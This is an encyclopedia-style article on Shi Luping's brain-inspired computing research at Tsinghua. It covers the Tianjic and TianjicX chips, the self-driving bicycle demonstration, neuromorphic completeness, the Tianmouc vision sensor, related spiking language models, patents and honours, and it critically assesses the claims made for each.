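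A 2019 news report reposted by Tencent Cloud lists members of the Tianjic chip team at Beijing Normal University, at a university in Singapore, and in Santa Barbara, where Deng was then working. Shi called the team's research "very preliminary" and credited its success to cooperation between disciplines.

### Shi's case for brain-inspired computing

In the Xinhua interview, Shi said that most AI was narrow, offering "one solution for only one scenario", and would struggle with complex problems that are uncertain, keep changing and come with too little data. He thought one of the best remedies was general AI with some characteristics of human intelligence. Wang and Zhao describe two main routes to it. Computer scientists use artificial neural networks, deep learning and conventional computers, while researchers who start from the brain use spiking networks and chips that imitate neurons and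 synapses.

Shi wanted to combine the two approaches. His group wrote in the abstract of the 2019 *Nature* paper on Tianjic (reproduced by the IDG/McGovern Institute, 2019) that they relied on incompatible platforms and that this was "retarding the development of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A chip that ran both kinds of network would remove the obstacle.

He also thought the time was right. Alan Turing and John von Neumann had hoped for general machine intelligence, he said, but the hardware of their day limited them to solving one problem at a time. Now better instruments were revealing more about the brain, supercomputers could simulate it, and engineers could make devices that use about as little energy as a neuron. He also argued that since silicon resembles carbon, and the brain achieves general intelligence with carbon, silicon should be able to do so too. The resemblance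 proves little, because a brain's abilities depend on how its cells connect and signal. Even if the argument worked, it would support an ordinary processor just as well as a brain-inspired one.

### General-purpose models and the reply from energy use

Much of Shi's complaint about narrow AI no longer applies, because a single large language model can now translate, write software, interpret images and answer questions on almost any subject. His description was already becoming outdated when he gave it, since OpenAI's GPT-3 could handle many language tasks in 2020 without separate training for each. These models are artificial neural networks that run mainly on graphics processors, which are conventional silicon chips. Their developers achieved this breadth by the computer-science route, using more data, larger networks and more computing power.

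General-purpose AI therefore did not need a platform that joined the two approaches. Shi's point about scarce data has held up better, since these models learn from enormous collections of text and images. Supporters of brain-inspired computing now mostly argue instead that it uses less energy and can respond in real time.

Zhang Xu, president of the Chinese Neuroscience Society, made the energy argument to *Science and Technology Daily* in September 2026. Zhang said the brain has 86 billion neurons and runs on 20 watts, while an AI system of the same size needs 8 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because Zhang did not explain what makes an AI system the same size as a brain, and a data centre can serve many people at once while a brain serves one. Zhang also helps set up companies in the field, but acknowledged that the technology is hard to master and that industry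 lacks engineers who know it. Shi had described the same shortage six years earlier.

The argument is stronger for machines that move, because they carry their own power supply and cannot always wait for an answer from a distant server. In August 2026 Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich had asked whether the world could supply enough electricity for one to ten billion humanoid robots that depended heavily on today's AI. If each used 100 watts for computing, ten billion would draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity output. According to the report, brain-inspired computing is entering robots through perception and low-level control. In such a robot it would work alongside a large general-purpose model without having to replace it.

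Shi's team has measured the advantage on a small scale. Tsinghua University's notice on TianjicX (2022), a later chip in the Tianjic family, describes a robot cat that ran several networks at once while it chased a mouse. The chip cut delays by 98.74 per cent, or about 80-fold, compared with Nvidia's Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. It also halved dynamic power, the part of a chip's consumption that depends on its activity. Nvidia launched the Jetson TX2 in 2017, so the test does not show how TianjicX would compare with newer hardware.

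Li Guoqi has applied the brain-inspired approach to language models. He moved to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in 2022 and had the idea the following year, according to *China Science Daily* (July 2026). He noticed that large models produce text one word at a time, and that the brain also processes information in sequence, updating its memory and letting old details fade as it goes. Most large models also use very simple units and get their power from having so many of them. Li wanted to give each unit richer behaviour, closer to that of a real neuron.

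Forgetting can greatly reduce the computation needed for long texts. A standard language model compares each token (a word or part of one) with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, or 8 trillion for 4 million tokens. A model that keeps a running summary needs only n updates, or 4 million. The practical gain is much smaller, because each update takes more work than a comparison and the rest of the network still has to process every token in both models.

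Li's group, whose members are 24 on average, trained models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Its first model, Shunxi 1.0 (SpikingBrain in English), started answering more than 100 times sooner than mainstream models when given an input of 4 million tokens. On a phone it produced text 4 to 15 times faster. Version 2.0 followed half a year later, cut the cost of training to a tenth and performed as well as strong conventional models. The group has released both versions openly.

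Both models still depend on fairly conventional hardware. The group trained them on 512 Chinese-made accelerator cards, which do the same job as Nvidia's graphics processors, and is only now working towards a dedicated brain-inspired chip. The savings so far have come from the design of the network, so they don't yet show that a language model needs the kind of chip Shi's centre builds.

The Academy and China's finance ministry have funded Li's group since 2024 through a programme for young teams whose research may take years to produce results. He also leads a non-profit laboratory for spiking models, which the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute opened in December 2025, according to Pandaily's *Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute Establishes Spiking Intelligence Lab*. He told *China Science Daily* that the hardest part is knowing the direction has value while having to admit it is still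 far from proven.

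## The Tianjic and Tianmouc chips, honours and present position

### The first and second Tianjic

The Tsinghua centre sent its first chip for manufacture in November 2015, fourteen months after the centre was founded. According to Tsinghua University, the team designed this first Tianjic to simulate large neural networks quickly and at low cost. The second version, which became known abroad, followed in October 2017. It has about 40,000 artificial neurons and 10 million synapses on a chip 3.8 millimetres square. Its 28-nanometre manufacturing process was already well behind that of the newest phone and desktop chips.

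The university adds that work on the first chip appeared in *Science Robotics* in December 2016, but it seems to have named the wrong publication. *A system hierarchy for brain-inspired computing* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, cites a 2016 article on brain-inspired robots by B. Zhang, Shi and S. Song as part of a sponsored supplement to *Science*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also publishes *Science Robotics*, released the supplement, *Brain-inspired intelligent robotics*, on 16 December 2016. Because the supplement was sponsored, the article carries less weight than a research paper in either journal would.

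### How one chip runs two kinds of network

ANN units exchange numbers, while SNN units exchange pulses and must store their voltage between them, so earlier chips generally suited only one kind. In *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*, Pei, Deng and colleagues (2019) divided both kinds of unit into the same parts, most of them named after parts of a nerve cell, and looked for circuits that the two could share.

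| Part of the core | When running an ANN | When running an SNN |
|---|---|---|
| Axon (input) | Fills one buffer with new numbers while the core works on another | Keeps a short history of incoming pulses |
| Synapse | Stores the weights | Stores the weights |
| Dendrite (calculation) | Multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results | Adds up the weighted pulses, skipping the multiplication where it can |
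| Soma (output) | Looks up the result of the function f in a table | Updates the voltage, compares it with the threshold, fires and resets |
| Router | Sends a packet containing a number | Sends a packet with no data, which itself counts as the pulse |

Because the two modes share so much of the circuitry, the combined core takes up only about 3 per cent more area than a core for one kind of network. A programmer can also set the input and output separately, so a core can take in pulses and send out numbers, or the reverse, to translate between two networks on the same chip.

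MIT Technology Review's *This autonomous bicycle shows China’s rising AI chip expertise* wrongly describes Tianjic as a conventional von Neumann design working alongside a brain-inspired one. The same circuits do both jobs, and each core keeps its weights next to the circuits that use them, unlike a von Neumann machine.

The chip has 156 of these cores. Each holds 256 neurons with up to 256 inputs apiece, which gives

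156 × 256 × 256 ≈ 10.2 million synapses.

The limit on inputs is a problem for large spiking networks, because a neuron with more inputs than one core can take has to spread them over several cores. If those cores can send only pulses, their partial sums lose much of their precision. Pei and colleagues set some cores to ANN mode to pass on the partial sums as numbers. Accuracy on a recognition task rose from 84.98 to 96.48 per cent, while power rose only from 0.397 to 0.406 watts. This is the most direct evidence that mixing the two modes is useful. However, the comparison was with the same chip using pulses alone, so it doesn't show that a hybrid network is better than a good ANN.

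The team also compared Tianjic with an Nvidia Titan Xp graphics processor on several types of network. Tianjic was between 1.6 and about 100 times faster, and it did between 12 and more than 10,000 times as much work for the same energy. John Timmer of Ars Technica called the energy figures "almost comical". He noted that other specialised AI chips were also very efficient but could not run such a range of networks. The highest ratios are probably due partly to the choice of processor for the comparison, since large graphics processors are poorly suited to small networks and especially to spiking networks.

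Tsinghua University also claims that Tianjic outperforms TrueNorth, IBM's 2014 spiking chip, in density, speed and bandwidth. TrueNorth is much larger, with a million neurons.

Shi proposed the hybrid architecture and supervised the project. Pei Jing was in charge of the chip's design principles, and Deng Lei was in charge of the design itself. In 2018 the group also developed two training methods suited to such hardware. WAGE trains a network using low-precision numbers, which need less memory, and STBP adapts backpropagation to spiking networks.

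### The self-driving bicycle

To demonstrate the chip, the team mounted one on a motorised bicycle and ran five networks on it at once. A convolutional network searched greyscale images of 70 by 70 pixels for a person and for obstacles. A second network, with 480 neurons, tracked the person from frame to frame. A spiking network recognised spoken commands, and a small ANN helped to keep the bicycle upright. The fifth, a "neural state machine" built partly from spiking neurons, combined the others' results and selected the bicycle's next action.

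The bicycle rode over a speed bump, turned and changed speed when told to, and followed a person while steering around obstacles. The chip ran several quite different networks together in real time, using only about 400 milliwatts.

In Caixin's *Bicycle That Learns Has a Lot to Teach Us About AI’s Future* (2019), Vera Chung, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney who was not involved in the work, said that others had already combined neural networks with chips but that the bicycle was a first. She thought the chip could also suit drones, simple vehicles and delivery robots. Shi declined to comment for the article.

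The bicycle's networks had finished their training before the ride, as *The New York Times* pointed out in an article republished by Pulse Uganda as *And Now, a Bicycle Built for None*. The bicycle was therefore not learning as it rode, contrary to Caixin's headline. The team told the newspaper by email that existing hardware could reproduce all the skills in the video, so the chip's advantage lay in efficiency, not in what it enabled the bicycle to do.

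The claim that Tianjic is a step towards artificial general intelligence is weaker still. Pei and colleagues based it on the chip's ability to run models from both computer science and neuroscience. According to Zhang and colleagues, the network that made the bicycle's decisions had only six states and nine conditions for moving between them. The bicycle could choose only among actions its designers had provided, whereas a general intelligence would have to handle tasks nobody had planned for.

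MIT Technology Review called the suggestion of a route to AGI "a bit bold". Timmer agreed that running and combining several algorithms was a step towards AGI, but a small one. He argued that a region of the brain can do several loosely related jobs, and that even deciding where to direct attention draws on memory, emotion and biases that evolved over millions of years.

In PBS's *The little bicycle that could, thanks to artificial intelligence* (2019), Alessandro Oltramari of Bosch thought chips like Tianjic could have wider uses if they could manage other complex tasks, such as handling objects. Georgios Dimou, who had worked on Intel's brain-inspired chips, told *The New York Times* that the field was "still in the trial and error stage".

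### Separating software from hardware

A program for one brain-inspired chip usually won't run on another, because each chip needs its own software tools. Ordinary computers avoid this problem because nearly all programming languages and processors are Turing complete, meaning that, given enough time and memory, each can carry out any computation the others can. Zhang and colleagues proposed a looser standard for brain-inspired machines in 2020. A system is "neuromorphic complete" if, for any computable function f and any permitted error ε, it can produce a function F such that

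‖F(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

for every valid input x. The system may calculate the answer step by step or use a neural network that has memorised it approximately. A chip can therefore qualify even if its basic operations are only to add up weighted inputs and replace negative results with zero.

The team wrote a compiler on this principle. It first describes a program in a form that does not depend on any chip, then uses small neural networks to approximate whatever the chosen chip cannot calculate exactly. The bicycle's networks and a simulation of flocking birds each ran on a graphics processor, Tianjic and a memristor-based design. Completeness guarantees that a program can run on a chip, but not that it will run efficiently. On the memristor design, approximating larger pieces of the bicycle's speech network at a time cut the area it needed from 121 to 2 square millimetres, but beyond a certain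 point, larger pieces made the area grow exponentially.

*Nature* published the paper with an independent commentary, *Brain-inspired computing boosted by new concept of completeness* (2020). In an extract republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, the commentator calls the concept a "breakthrough solution" to the problem of incompatible tools. The commentator also says that without common software, researchers struggle to compare how different chips perform on the same algorithm.

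### TianjicX

TianjicX followed in June 2022, in a *Science Robotics* paper with Ma Songchen as first author and Shi as last. Its main advance was sharing the chip among several tasks. TianjicX can give each task its own portion of the hardware and schedule when it runs, so a robot can carry out tasks independently or make one wait for another. In the cat-and-mouse game, the robot recognised and tracked sounds, identified objects, avoided obstacles and made decisions at the same time. The chip cut delays about 80-fold and halved dynamic power in that game compared with Nvidia's Jetson TX2. Tsinghua University gives the chip's peak efficiency as 3.2 trillion operations per second per watt, against 1.28 trillion for Tianjic, although both use a 28-nanometre process. The newer figure counts only dynamic power, so the true gain may be less than 2.5-fold.

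### Tianmouc and its two pathways

Tianjic processes signals from sensors, while Tianmouc is itself a sensor. An ordinary camera sends out every pixel of every frame, even when nothing in the scene has changed, so making it faster, sharper and more precise at once produces more data than a car or robot can easily handle. The human visual system divides the work between a ventral pathway, which identifies what is in view, and a dorsal pathway, which guides quick action. Shi and Zhao Rong's team built a similar division into Tianmouc. They sent the chip for manufacture in 2023 and described it in *Nature* in May 2024.

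Tianmouc's "cognition-oriented" pathway works much like an ordinary camera. It records colour at 30 frames per second with 10-bit precision, which distinguishes 1,024 levels of brightness. The "action-oriented" pathway records only how each point differs from the same point a moment earlier, which reveals movement, and from its neighbours, which reveals edges and textures. In most scenes these differences are close to zero, and the chip discards those below a chosen threshold. This pathway runs at 757 to 10,000 frames per second but loses precision as it speeds up. At top speed it records little more than whether a difference is positive, negative or too small to count.

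Each kind of information compensates for a weakness in another. For example, a sudden flash overwhelms the comparison over time but barely affects the comparison between neighbouring pixels. When neither the camera nor the scene is moving, the comparison over time produces almost nothing, but the comparison between pixels still shows the edges. The colour image supplies fine detail that the fast pathway misses.

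The team tested the saving in data by filming lightning at 10,000 frames per second. A conventional camera with the same resolution, speed and precision would produce

640 × 320 pixels × 10,000 frames × 2 bits ≈ 4.1 billion bits per second,

or 512 megabytes. Tianmouc's fast pathway needed about 50 megabytes per second at its peak, a saving of 90 per cent. With finer precision and 1,515 frames per second, the saving was about 80 per cent. The amount depends on the scene, because heavy traffic creates many more differences than an empty road.

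The chip also has a dynamic range of 130 decibels, so the brightest light it can measure is about 3 million times as strong as the faintest. The team achieved this by combining the two pathways and their high and low sensitivity settings. Tsinghua University lists the range together with 10,000 frames per second and 10-bit precision, but the speed and the precision belong to different pathways, so Tianmouc does not take 10-bit pictures at that speed.

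For a more realistic test, the researchers drove a car fitted with the sensor through dim streets, tunnels and sudden flashes of light. The system detected objects better overall with both pathways than with either alone. The sensor used an average of 328 milliwatts and sent less than 80 megabytes per second. Those figures exclude the computer that recognised the objects. It was an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin rather than a Tianjic chip, so the test did not show Tianmouc and Tianjic working together. The colour pathway has only 320 by 320 pixels, about a tenth of a megapixel. The team expects better manufacturing to raise the resolution.

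### Publications and products since 2024

In 2024 the group also published a design in *Nature Electronics* modelled on dendrites, the branches through which nerve cells receive signals. Tsinghua University's list of Shi's publications for 2025 has two conference papers, neither of which introduces a chip comparable to Tianjic or Tianmouc. One is on a chatbot for teaching the liberal arts, and the other, with Shi as first author, is on general-purpose brain-inspired computing.

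Use outside the laboratory is less well documented. Tsinghua says that in 2025 the team improved a shared platform for its two chip families and worked with industry to deliver hardware for robots and autonomous driving. In August 2026 the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology listed further uses in brain simulation, medicine, "digital brains" and smart cities. Neither university names a customer or says how many chips are in service, so these uses may be anything from trials to regular products.

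Lynxi Technologies, a Beijing company, has close ties to the group. Wu Zhenzhi, a co-author of the 2019 Tianjic paper, gave Lynxi as his affiliation. The patent database Trea lists eight US patents under Shi's name, and Lynxi owns four of them, all granted in 2022 and 2023. The four cover a brain-like computing chip, ways to run several tasks in parallel and methods for moving data around a chip, so Shi appears to have helped invent technology that Lynxi owns. The patents do not show whether he founded the company, holds shares in it or has a post there.

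### Honours

| Honour | Year | Awarding body | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Technology Award | Probably 2004 | Singapore national award | Shi, probably with colleagues |
| Fellow of SPIE | Not given | SPIE, the international optics society | Shi |
| National Innovation and Pioneer Award | Not given | Chinese national award | Listed as Shi's |
| China's top ten advances of 2019 | January 2020 | Members of the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering | Shi and his team, for Tianjic |
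| Leading technology award | November 2024 | World Internet Conference | Team, for Tianmouc |
| China's top ten advances of 2024 | January 2025 | Members of the same two academies | Shi and Zhao's team, for Tianmouc |
| Beijing Natural Science Award, first prize | 2024 | Beijing municipality | Shi's team |
| Zu Chongzhi Award, outstanding achievement | July 2025 | Not given | Project led by Shi |

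Falling Walls names Shi as a winner of the Singapore award but gives no year. The Data Storage Institute won it in 2004, 2005 and 2006. The 2004 award is the most likely to be his, because the research on layered discs contributed to it.

The Shanghai university lists the last two prizes in the table as awards to Shi himself. But Tsinghua's own announcement, *Project "Basic Theories and Architectures of Heterogeneous Integrated Neuromorphic Computing"* (2026), says the Beijing prize went to his team, and in *2024 2nd Zu Chongzhi Award for Frontier AI Innovation Unveiled* (2026) Tsinghua names a project as the winner. The National Innovation and Pioneer Award comes from the same Shanghai list, so it may also have been a team award.

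The academies' top-ten lists carry some weight because scientists and engineers from many fields vote on them. According to Tsinghua University, the 2019 citation described Tianjic as a chip "towards Artificial General Intelligence", which repeats the team's most doubtful claim.

### Position in late 2026

Shi remains a professor in Tsinghua's Department of Precision Instrument and most likely still directs the Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research. His Tsinghua CV dates the directorship from September 2014 to "Now", and the university still listed it as current after adding several notices to his pages in July 2026. The Shanghai university's profile of August 2026 calls him the center's "founding director", which could also describe someone who has since stepped down, but neither university names a successor.

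He also still directs the national engineering research centre for optical memory and chairs the Brain-Inspired Intelligence Industry Innovation Alliance.
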